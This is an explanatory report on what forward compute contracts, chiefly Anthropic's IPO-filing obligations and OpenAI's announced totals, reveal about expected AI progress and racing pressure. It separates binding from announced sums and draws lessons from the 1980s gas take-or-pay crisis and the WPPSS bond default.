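# What forward compute contracts reveal about expected AI progress and racing pressure

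## What a forward compute contract is and why forecasters read it

A forward compute contract is an agreement to buy or rent computing capacity that a supplier will deliver later, often over several years. The main buyers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The sellers are cloud companies, chip firms and data-center owners. "Compute" here means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, together with the buildings, cooling and electricity those chips need. The industry often measures it in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power.

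Developers sign such contracts because they own very little of the hardware they use. Cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Outsiders learned much more about these contracts in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document required to sell shares to the public. As of the November 10 amendment, the company's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, totaled $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

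Forecasters read these contracts because compute is one of the few inputs to AI progress that outsiders can count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes compute scaling as the key physical trend behind progress at the leading labs. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing power grew even faster, around fourfold a year. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. A contract signed in 2026 for chips that arrive in 2029 is early evidence of how much compute the developer plans to have by then.

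### Why developers sign years ahead

Large blocks of capacity take a long time to assemble. A developer needs a site with a big power connection, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) stresses that empty land is no substitute. The site's value lies in its completed grid connection, permits, equipment and a construction crew already at work. Few companies control such sites, which is why Anthropic's data-center program draws on several developers at once.

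Construction comes next. In August 2025 Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, took up an option on another 160 megawatts at the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in western New York. TeraWulf expected the expansion to operate in the second half of 2026, roughly a year later, on a campus that already existed, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025). Schedules also slip. In November 2025 the cloud provider CoreWeave disclosed that an outside developer had fallen behind on a key facility, as SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025) reported.

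Installing chips is quick by comparison. In May 2025, CoreWeave said it took about three months to get from delivery to first revenue, and it later said it took weeks. Getting a place in the queue for chips takes longer. Anthropic has already committed to capacity on Google's AI chips (TPUs) for delivery between 2028 and 2031, as Zinner (2026) found in the S-1 for *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

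A developer that waits has to buy whatever is left. By August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive was describing its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). The hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year by May. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) ties this swing to $5 billion of short-term compute. The same capacity would have cost something under a long contract too, so not all of the $5 billion was a penalty for buying late, but it gives a sense of what a shortage can do to a fast-growing company. In *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown warns that companies that lose capacity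 they had already reserved may not find a replacement on comparable terms within a reasonable time.

### One site and the companies behind it

A developer's contract is usually one of several linked commitments. The commitments behind Lake Mariner, one of five sites where Anthropic plans to house more than 1 GW of Google's chips, are an example.

The chips and the building have separate owners. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. TeraWulf's project companies borrow money, put up the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Almost every payment in the chain depends on Anthropic's money. Two larger suppliers, Broadcom and Google, provide backstops for parts of the chain, meaning they promise to cover some of the loss if a buyer stops paying. The obligations below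 are those that Epoch AI describes.

| Who owes | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| AI XPV Platform | Its lenders | Interest and principal on up to $34.5 billion, drawn in stages as racks arrive |
| Anthropic | AI XPV Platform | Five years of lease payments on the racks |
| TeraWulf's project companies | Their lenders | Interest and principal on $3.2 billion of construction debt |
| Fluidstack | TeraWulf's project companies | Rent for an initial ten years, starting as each building is ready |
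| Anthropic | Fluidstack | Payments for the space and for deployment and operating services |
| Broadcom | AI XPV Platform's senior lenders | Part of any shortfall, if Anthropic defaults and the racks do not cover the debt |
| Google | The Lake Mariner project | Missed rent or a termination payment, if Fluidstack defaults |

Fluidstack owes rent for ten years, but the lease on the chips lasts five. After that, someone must either renew the lease on the aging chips or fill the halls with new ones.

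In other cases, a single cloud provider combines several of these roles. CoreWeave borrows to buy chips, rents many of the data centers that house them, and sells access to them. It reported $25.1 billion of debt in its quarterly report for early 2026, *1Q26 10-Q* (2026), and stated that its revenue comes primarily from committed contracts. The loans are often tied to particular customers. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, lists one loan for chips that serve an OpenAI contract and another, of $8.5 billion, for chips that serve one unnamed customer. The provider can therefore borrow because a developer has signed a contract, but it must repay the debt on schedule whatever the developer later decides.

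### The forms a contract takes

The most familiar form is the cloud minimum spend, in which a developer promises to buy at least a set dollar amount of services from a cloud company by a set date. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and it owes all three sums even if the capacity sits idle. It pays only as the clouds deliver (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a cloud that builds late gets its money late.

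Under an equipment lease, the developer rents specific machines for a fixed term. Anthropic has such a lease with Broadcom, separate from the one in the table, and can pay up to $42 billion of the quarterly fees with notes (essentially IOUs). According to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. An arrangement like this postpones the bill without reducing it, so low cash payments in the early years are a poor guide to the size of the commitment.

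A building lease covers the data center itself. The tenant may be a cloud company, as at Lake Mariner, so the lease will not appear among the AI developer's own obligations. The law firm Cooley, which advised Fluidstack, valued Fluidstack's three ten-year leases there at about $6.7 billion, or about $16 billion if Fluidstack uses every option to extend (*Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements*, 2025). Fluidstack is committed only to the smaller amount.

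Power contracts reserve electricity, or the grid connection that carries it, for several years. The developer may not sign these contracts itself, either. CoreWeave pays for the power its data centers use, and the lenders behind its $8.5 billion loan require it to protect itself against swings in that cost.

A compute future is a standardized, exchange-traded contract whose value follows the rental price of computing at a set later date. A trader can hold one without running a chip, and can normally get out early by making the opposite trade. Futures therefore carry information about expected prices, but they do not add computing capacity or tie a developer to a particular supplier.

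Suppliers report most of these agreements as backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. The revenue in CoreWeave's backlog is conditional on the company delivering the service and keeping it available, so a backlog figure is a forecast of the supplier's performance as well as its customers'.

### Paying for capacity that goes unused

Many compute contracts contain a take-or-pay clause, which obliges the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a developer reserves 100 units of capacity at $1 each, with an 80% minimum, and then uses only 60. It pays for 80. In general:

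payment = price × the larger of (units used) and (minimum share × units reserved)

| Units used | Units paid for | Cost per unit used |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | $2.00 |
| 60 | 80 | $1.33 |
| 80 | 80 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $1.00 |

If demand is weak and the developer uses fewer than 80 units, it still pays for 80, so each unit it uses costs more. A developer using 60 units can use another 20 at no extra cost, so it has a strong reason to find a use for them, such as cutting prices for customers or doing another training run.

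Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon work this way. According to Zinner, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to certain adjustments, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. Other contracts are much looser. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reasonably valued the deal at almost $45 billion over three years, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice.

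### The same chips can train models or serve customers

Developers use compute for research and training new models, which pays off later if at all, and for inference, meaning running finished models for customers, which brings in money now. Most contracts do not commit the buyer to either use. A minimum spend is set in dollars, and the developer can split the capacity as it likes and change the split later.

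According to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data center while renting out capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The same data centers could support one developer's research or serve another's customers, depending on who was paying for the capacity at the time.

The split can also be lopsided without outsiders knowing at the time. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. A developer may be unable to move some capacity to research because cloud companies use it to sell access to the developer's models through their own platforms. Epoch AI puts this portion at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so Anthropic could still move most of its compute.

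This is a serious problem for forecasters, because a large order for 2029 might mean that the buyer expects to train a far more capable model, or expects many more people to use models much like today's. The buyer may not have decided yet.

### Two claims to test

Commentators draw two main conclusions from these commitments.

The disclosure claim is that compute commitments reveal developers' private forecasts of AI progress. On this view, a developer sees its own unreleased models, costs and customer accounts, and would not sign for hundreds of billions of dollars unless that evidence pointed to rapid progress. Anthropic's record fits this claim, but it can also be explained without private information. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-center plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and by May 2026 its revenue was running above $47 billion a year.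 But revenue had also grown tenfold during 2025, and anyone who extended that trend could have reached the same plan without seeing an unreleased model. The main rival explanation is that developers are covering growth in demand for the products they already sell and insuring themselves against a shortage.

According to the lock-in claim, compute commitments hold developers in a race. Anthropic's compute bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a threat to the company's margins if demand slows. A company in that position may feel it cannot delay its next model. The main rival explanation is that developers would race anyway because each fears losing to the others, and that the contracts result from the race rather than cause it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading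 of the S-1 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) fits this explanation. He takes the company's position to be that it will not slow down on its own and will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic would have that motive even without compute contracts, though fixed bills could make it stronger.

Testing either claim means taking a contract apart in a particular order, because a mistake at an early step carries through to every later one. Someone who takes a cancelable total for a binding one, for instance, will overstate the demand it implies and then the progress that demand is supposed to require. The questions are:

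1. How much of the announced total must the buyer actually pay?
2. Would that promise hold if the buyer wanted out, or would the two sides renegotiate?
3. If the purchase proves a mistake, who loses the money: the developer, the cloud provider, the lenders or a company that gave a backstop?
4. How much demand would make the purchase sensible?
5. How much of that demand depends on better models, rather than wider use of existing ones?
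6. Did the buyer sign because of what it expects, or to keep capacity away from rivals?
7. How much more would slowing down cost the buyer now than if it had not signed?

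## Separating binding payments from announced totals

The announced total of a compute deal often combines money the buyer must pay with money it may never pay. The firm commitment is the part the buyer cannot cancel as long as the supplier meets its obligations. Press releases rarely separate the two, so analysts usually have to do so from company filings, one contract at a time.

### Five kinds of promise

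Contract terms fall into five groups, listed here from most to least binding.

1. Non-cancelable minimums. The buyer owes at least a set sum and can leave only if the supplier breaks the contract. Count the whole minimum.
2. Cancelable periods. After an initial period, one or both sides may leave on notice. Count only the payments up to the earliest possible exit.
3. Payments that depend on delivery. The buyer owes nothing until the supplier hands over the capacity. Count these separately, with the expected delivery date.
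4. Options. The buyer may take more capacity but does not have to. Count nothing until it does.
5. Stated targets. These include letters of intent, spending plans and goals in gigawatts. Count nothing.

The wording of a filing helps with the sorting. "At least" introduces a minimum, "up to" introduces a ceiling, and "we expect" introduces a forecast. For a cancelable contract with a monthly fee, the calculation is:

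firm amount = monthly fee × (months left in the initial period + months of notice)

A three-year rental at $100 million a month would have an announced total of $3.6 billion. If the buyer can leave on three months' notice once the first six months are over, its firm commitment at signing is nine months of payments, or $900 million.

Payments that depend on delivery are the hardest to classify. The buyer cannot cancel, so the contract is good evidence of what it wanted when it signed. But the buyer pays only if the supplier delivers, so the full sum overstates future payments if construction is delayed. Some deals also depend on a loan or permit that nobody has secured yet, and those may never take effect.

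### What Anthropic must pay

Anthropic's IPO filing suits this exercise because it gives exit terms as well as sums. The sums changed during the share sale. Anthropic left the total blank on October 26, then gave it as $895.4 billion in the first amendment, on November 2. That amendment also raised the Google minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, as Rijo noted. The second amendment, on November 10, gave the current figure of $900.9 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17, and the registration took effect a day later, when the company priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The final prospectus is the best starting point for updating the ledger below.

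The terms come from the accounts of the filing by Sean and Zinner. The last column applies the sorting procedure.

| Contract | Announced sum | Period | How Anthropic can leave | Firm part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | $121.3bn |
| Amazon cloud | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | $110.0bn |
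| Microsoft cloud | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a breach by Microsoft, or block by block for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | $44.9bn if Microsoft delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 | At most about $28bn from October 2026 |
| Later capacity on Google's TPU chips | Estimated $125bn to $150bn | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, price and deployment conditions | No firm figure |

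The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the total. Sean calculates that they would cost roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. The real payments probably start lower and rise. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that the obligations table in the November 2 amendment listed $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, including long-term commitments other than the three clouds.

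Much of the rest is leases. By June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). These belong in the delivery group because rent starts when the owner hands over the building or the machines. Some of the power terms run for 20 years, which helps explain why Anthropic's obligations stretch to 2045.

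Under a newer program, Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Some of that rent may already be in the $321.4 billion, so adding the two could double-count it.

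Cape Fear Advisors also found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion November 2 total either depended on another company's financing, facilities or approvals or carried termination rights. Subtracting that amount leaves $681.6 billion, a reasonable upper limit for Anthropic's firm commitments. The $276.2 billion owed to the three clouds is a cautious lower limit. The firm total is probably nearer the upper limit, since leases for specialized equipment rarely let the tenant cancel, but much of the money still depends on suppliers finishing their work. The November 10 total is only $5.5 billion higher, so using it wouldn't change these estimates much.

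According to EconoTimes, the November 10 amendment makes $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

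Half of the $900.9 billion is therefore no help in forecasting compute before 2031. The steep rise after September 2027 also depends on the less certain payments. The obligations table lists only $44.4 billion for 2028, far below the $117 billion average for the period, so leases that have not started and conditional arrangements must make up much of the difference. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements, Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion to fall due by September 30, 2027.

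### The SpaceXAI contract, step by step

SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, rents Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic. This deal has the widest gap in the ledger between the announced total and binding payments, and its terms have already changed once.

Bloomberg valued Anthropic's deal with SpaceX at almost $45 billion, but at most $7.5 billion was firm under the terms in SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus. The fee was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could give 90 days' notice to end the deal once the first three months were over, so at most six months of fees were binding. The real figure was lower because SpaceX charged a reduced fee while the capacity came online. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with the ones Anthropic filed in October.

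By October the companies had amended the agreements, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The fee reaches about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The non-cancelable period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. After that, either side can still leave on 90 days' notice.

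If Anthropic gives notice at once, the most it could owe is $27.9 billion, or 23% of the announced total. This assumes that the later period runs to the last day of March, so that the last payment would cover June 2027. Anthropic would then pay $3.1 billion a month for the nine months from October 2026 through June 2027.

The true figure is lower, since the full fee starts only in December and one agreement can end before the other. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the first agreement can end in early April at the earliest and the second at the end of May. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid an average of $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, and that is a fair guess at the fee for October and November. Two months at that rate and four months at the full fee come to about $15.8 billion. The second agreement's fees for April and May would add to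 this, but outsiders cannot calculate them because Anthropic gives the $3.1 billion monthly fee only as a combined figure for both agreements. The firm commitment from October is between $16 billion and $28 billion.

Anthropic's $900.9 billion total seems to include SpaceXAI fees only for the months Anthropic cannot cancel. In the November 2 amendment, $69.8 billion fell due within 12 months. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of that to longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable arrangements, which leaves about $19.7 billion for SpaceXAI and any other short-term deals. A full year of SpaceXAI fees would come to more than $34 billion. If this reading is right, subtracting the cancelable SpaceXAI fees from the total would be a mistake, because it already excludes them.

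SpaceX can also end the contract, which matters for estimates of how much compute Anthropic will have. In June, SpaceX told Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. The contract is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's capacity in 2028. Even through 2027 the capacity is not secure, since either company could end the arrangement before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives.

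### Why press totals run from $475 billion to $900 billion

Anthropic left the total blank in October, so reporters and analysts added up the parts themselves, and they chose different parts.

| Total | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | October 26 | Cloud purchases only |
| $542bn to $567bn | October 26 | $417bn of commitments, plus $125bn to $150bn of later capacity |
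| Up to $750bn | October 26 | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Up to $750bn | October 21 | Draft prospectus, including deals still under negotiation |
| About $800bn | October 28 | One analyst's reading of the first public filing |
| $895.4bn | November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30 |
| $900.9bn | November 10 | The same, as amended |

Kahn gave both the $475 billion and the higher figure that includes chip leases. The identical $750 billion in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026) came from the earlier draft, and up to $150 billion of it covered deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Sums still under negotiation belong with the targets, even if the deals are likely to close.

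Forlini's range adds the estimate for later chip capacity to $417 billion of other commitments. The article describes the $417 billion as one deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025, but it also mentions various providers and terms of one to 20 years, which suggests that the figure is the sum of many contracts. The $800 billion figure is Mowshowitz's estimate.

The reported total of Anthropic's commitments rose from $475 billion in October to $900.9 billion two weeks later in November, mostly because the later figure counted more kinds of contract. The changes that are easy to trace over those weeks were much smaller, such as the extra $6.8 billion for Google and the $5.5 billion difference between the first two amendments.

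The $900.9 billion total is the best single figure for what Anthropic has signed, but it is a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay if it changes its mind, because it includes conditional arrangements. Anthropic leaves the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for later capacity out of its table of contractual obligations, but some of that capacity could be among the conditional arrangements in the wider total. Adding the whole estimate to that total could therefore count some capacity twice.

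### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's binding payments are harder to separate from its announced totals. PitchBook (2026) dates its IPO filing to June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic's first filing, which was confidential. But the totals in circulation come from announcements, investor briefings and press reports, which seldom include exit terms.

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
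| About $1.4tn | November 2025 | Announced deals and plans over about eight years | Mostly targets |
| About $600bn | February 2026 | Planned compute spending through 2030, as told to investors | Target |
| About $665bn | March 31, 2026 | Reported purchase commitments | Nearest to firm, with unknown exit terms |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the $1.4 trillion "commitments," but the deals behind it were at very different stages. OpenAI's September 2025 agreement with Nvidia, for at least 10 GW of systems, was a letter of intent, which announces a plan and leaves the binding contract for later. The $600 billion was a spending plan rather than a debt, and a company can revise such a plan at its next board meeting.

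Press accounts disagree on whether OpenAI's plans then shrank or grew. Both readings can come from comparing figures in the table that cover different periods and different kinds of promise, so neither comparison is valid. Going from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion looks like a cut of more than half, while going from $600 billion in February to $665 billion at the end of March looks like an increase.

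The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion does not by itself show that OpenAI planned to buy less compute before 2030. The first figure covered about eight years and the second covers about five, and a growing business tends to spend more in later years. If OpenAI's spending grew by about 23% a year, an eight-year, $1.4 trillion program would cost $600 billion in its first five years, so the two figures would describe the same plan. If spending grew by 50% a year, the first five years would cost only about $375 billion, and February's $600 billion plan would be an increase for those years.

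The apparent increase is equally doubtful, because a commitment total larger than a spending plan need not mean the plan has grown. Purchase commitments can run well past 2030, as half of Anthropic's do. If OpenAI's were spread the same way, about $330 billion of the $665 billion would fall due by the end of 2030, which is little more than half of its $600 billion plan. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's actual schedule is not public.

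Individual projects are better evidence that some announcements did not bind. OpenAI dropped an expansion of a campus it was already using in Abilene, Texas, and put its Stargate project in the UK on hold. Microsoft took over capacity in Norway that OpenAI had planned to use. Whatever OpenAI had agreed to for these projects, no non-cancelable minimum held it to them.

These retreats do not establish that OpenAI wanted less compute overall. A developer may leave one site because of its cost, power supply or delivery date and then buy the same capacity elsewhere. If another company takes over the space, the industry's total capacity may not change. A forecaster should remove the site from OpenAI's list and wait for evidence about a replacement, without treating the whole loss as a drop in expected demand.

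The $665 billion figure is best read as the upper limit of OpenAI's firm commitments in early 2026, and an unknown part of it was cancelable or dependent on delivery. The company's prospectus, once public, should contain the details needed to compile a ledger for OpenAI like Anthropic's above.

### Common mistakes

- Counting one site under several sellers. Adding Fluidstack's $6.7 billion of leases at Lake Mariner to Anthropic's payments for the site counts the same buildings twice. The same thing happens when someone adds Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers' backlogs. Amazon's cloud backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September already includes Anthropic's $110 billion if Amazon books the contract in full, as Sean's comparison of the two figures assumes.

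- Missing an overlap because the names do not match. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, of which only four appeared by name on both sides. The cloud company Akamai has disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic does not name Akamai in its prospectus. An outsider who adds the $11.6 billion to Anthropic's total may be counting it a second time.

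- Adding minimums to ceilings. Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to four suppliers. That figure is the sum of the October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft ($269.4 billion) and the SpaceXAI ceiling ($120.5 billion). The result is neither a minimum nor a maximum. With the firm part of the SpaceXAI deal in place of its ceiling, the sum is at most about $297 billion.

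- Counting an amended contract as a new one. The $45 billion SpaceX deal that Bloomberg reported in May and the $120.5 billion deal in Anthropic's filing are two versions of one relationship. Adding them gives $165.5 billion, which Anthropic never agreed to spend.

- Treating targets as debts. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was more than twice the purchase commitments it reportedly had a few months later. Someone who started from the larger number would have included more than $700 billion that OpenAI did not owe.

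## Testing whether a take-or-pay promise will hold

Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion and has few ways to end the contracts as long as the companies meet their obligations. It might still pay less if demand for its models collapsed, because a supplier whose customer is in trouble can accept less money sooner instead of suing for the full amount. The best evidence on how suppliers choose comes from the US natural gas industry, where pipelines signed take-or-pay contracts after a shortage in the 1970s and spent much of the next decade getting out of them.

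### How the gas contracts went wrong

Until the mid-1980s, interstate gas pipelines bought gas from producers, moved it and resold it, mainly to local gas utilities. *Gas Inventory Charges* (Manning, Carretta and White, 1990) describes parallel contracts between producers, pipelines and utilities that stayed fairly stable for many years.

Shortages disturbed this arrangement in the 1970s. Federal regulators controlled the price of gas sold across state lines but not gas sold within a state, which split the country into two markets. According to the law journal note *Lenape Resources* (1997), interstate pipelines tried to secure supplies with risky long-term contracts, often at high prices. The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 temporarily applied federal price rules to both markets and lifted price controls on "new" gas in stages, which encouraged drilling.

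Most of the gas contracts that later caused trouble date from 1977 to 1982. Looper (2011) reports in *Take-or-Pay Crisis V2.0* that pipeline companies promised to take or pay for at least 80% of a producer's gas, at the highest legal price, for ten years or more. A company that paid for gas without taking it could usually collect that gas later, typically within five years.

By 1982 there was more gas than buyers wanted. Higher prices had increased supply, and then warm winters, a recession and falling oil prices cut consumption. Contract prices stayed at least 20% above the price of new gas, so the pipelines struggled to sell what they had promised to buy. Their take-or-pay exposure passed $5 billion by the end of 1983, according to the US Justice Department's Supreme Court petition *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989). By 1986 it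 was $10.7 billion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC to Keep Crediting Plan for Interstates* (1990).

For a while the pipelines could pass the problem on to local utilities. Most utilities had only one pipeline to buy from, and a "minimum bill" made them pay part of its costs even if they bought nothing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, removed that protection and then reshaped the industry through a series of orders.

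| Order | Year | What FERC changed | Effect on the pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 1984 | Took the cost of gas out of minimum bills | Customers could buy less, but pipelines still owed producers |
| 436 | 1985 | Pushed pipelines to carry gas for anyone and let customers swap purchase rights for transport rights | Customers could buy cheaper gas directly from producers |
| 500 | 1987, final version 1989 | Encouraged settlements and spread their cost across producers, pipelines and customers | Pipelines gained bargaining power and a way to recover some costs |
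| 636 | 1992 | Ended the pipelines' role as gas merchants | Pipelines had to end or change their remaining supply contracts |

Orders 380 and 436 freed the pipelines' customers but left the pipelines bound by their contracts with producers. In 1987 a federal appeals court faulted FERC for failing to deal with this in Order 436, and FERC responded with Order 500. Anthropic's fixed compute bills leave it similarly exposed. But Anthropic accepted that risk when it signed, whereas regulators imposed much of the pipelines' risk on them, so a developer would have a weaker case for public help.

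FERC's *Order No. 636* (1992) completed the change. As Crow put it in the Oil & Gas Journal, pipelines could now deliver gas but not own it. According to the D.C. Circuit (2007), customers such as Sunoco gave up their agreements to buy gas from the pipeline company Transco as a result, but Transco still owed producers for the gas and eventually settled with most of them.

### What the courts decided and what the pipelines paid

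Looper reports that most interstate pipelines stopped performing their contracts and left producers to sue. The producers had the stronger legal case. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit explained that a take-or-pay clause gives the seller the risk of producing the gas and the buyer the risk that demand falls. A buyer who pleads weak demand is therefore asking the court to undo the bargain.

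Pipelines tried many other defenses. *The Rules of the Game* (Strohl, 1988) lists commercial impracticability, force majeure (events outside a party's control), unconscionability and the argument that the payments were penalties. Courts generally rejected the penalty argument because the clause gave the buyer two ways to perform, taking the gas or paying for it. Looper cites judgments against pipelines ranging from $50 million against Oneok in 1984 to more than $600 million against Tenneco in 1988.

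Buyers had a better chance when something other than the market kept them from using the gas. In *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano Incorporated* (1985), a New Mexico potash producer asked to be excused from its minimum payments. The trial court ordered it to pay $3.4 million, but the Tenth Circuit reversed because state pollution rules had led the plant to use less gas. By the same reasoning, a law that barred an AI developer from using its capacity might excuse payments that a voluntary slowdown would not.

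Despite their strong position, producers accepted far less than the face value of their claims. By the end of 1989 the pipelines had paid about $8.6 billion to settle $16 billion of accrued claims and $28 billion of future claims. The Justice Department puts the average settlement at 18.6 cents per dollar of claims, although these totals give 19.5 cents. Looper, citing the same FERC order, gives 14.6 cents.

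All of these figures make escaping the obligations look cheaper than it was, because the future claims covered gas still in the ground, which a producer could sell to someone else after giving up its claim. Dividing the $8.6 billion by only the $16 billion already owed gives 54 cents per dollar. The real price of the past claims was probably between the earlier figures and 54 cents. *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reports an industry survey average of about 37 cents for April to September 1989, assuming that its "370 on the dollar" is a misprint.

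The pipelines also passed on part of the cost. They absorbed $3.4 billion, billed their customers directly for about the same amount and recovered the remaining $1.8 billion or so through surcharges. That left them paying less than 8 cents per dollar of claims. Even so, according to a 1992 conference paper, *FERC Order 636 and how it affects different segments*, take-or-pay costs led to widespread downgrades of pipeline debt and drove several major companies into bankruptcy or close to it. A buyer can win a large discount and still be in serious trouble if the original promise was big enough.

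FERC and the pipelines disagreed about how much the regulator had helped. FERC refused to rewrite the contracts but said Order 500 had been instrumental in encouraging settlements. The order let a pipeline refuse to carry a producer's gas unless the producer credited that gas against what the pipeline owed. The pipelines' trade association replied that settlements had happened in spite of FERC's actions. In its survey, less than 2% of the gas transported had produced any credits, so the credits themselves did little. The right to bill customers probably mattered more, because a pipeline that could recover part of a settlement could afford to offer a larger one.

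### When the promise itself is void

Utilities in the Pacific Northwest made a stricter promise than the gas pipelines did, and most of the money was never paid. The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a public agency that built nuclear plants for the region's utilities. In June 1976 the head of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold them power, warned that it might not be able to meet their needs by mid-1983, according to Financial History (2022). Eighty-eight utilities agreed to sponsor two more plants, numbers 4 and 5. Each utility owed its share of the bonds whether or not anyone finished or ran the plants, according to *Financial Community's Perceived Impacts Which Could Result From Default*, a 1982 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

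WPPSS sold about $2.25 billion of bonds, which would cost about $7.2 billion to repay with interest. After years of cost overruns, it canceled both plants in January 1982, when investors would not buy more of its debt. That left the utilities owing money for power they would never receive. Chemical Bank, the trustee for the bondholders, sued them in May 1982, and a trial court upheld the agreements. OPALCO, a small cooperative facing a $45 million share of the debt and a 60% rate increase, filed for bankruptcy protection at the end of 1982 without waiting for the appeal.

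In April 1983 officials tentatively agreed on a rescue plan, but the San Francisco Fed's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) judged final approval unlikely because so many parties had to consent. In June the Washington Supreme Court ruled that many of the state's utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the agreements. WPPSS defaulted that summer on all $2.25 billion, then the largest municipal bond default in US history, as reported in Time's *Fallout from a record default spreads from Washington State to Wall Street*. Bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

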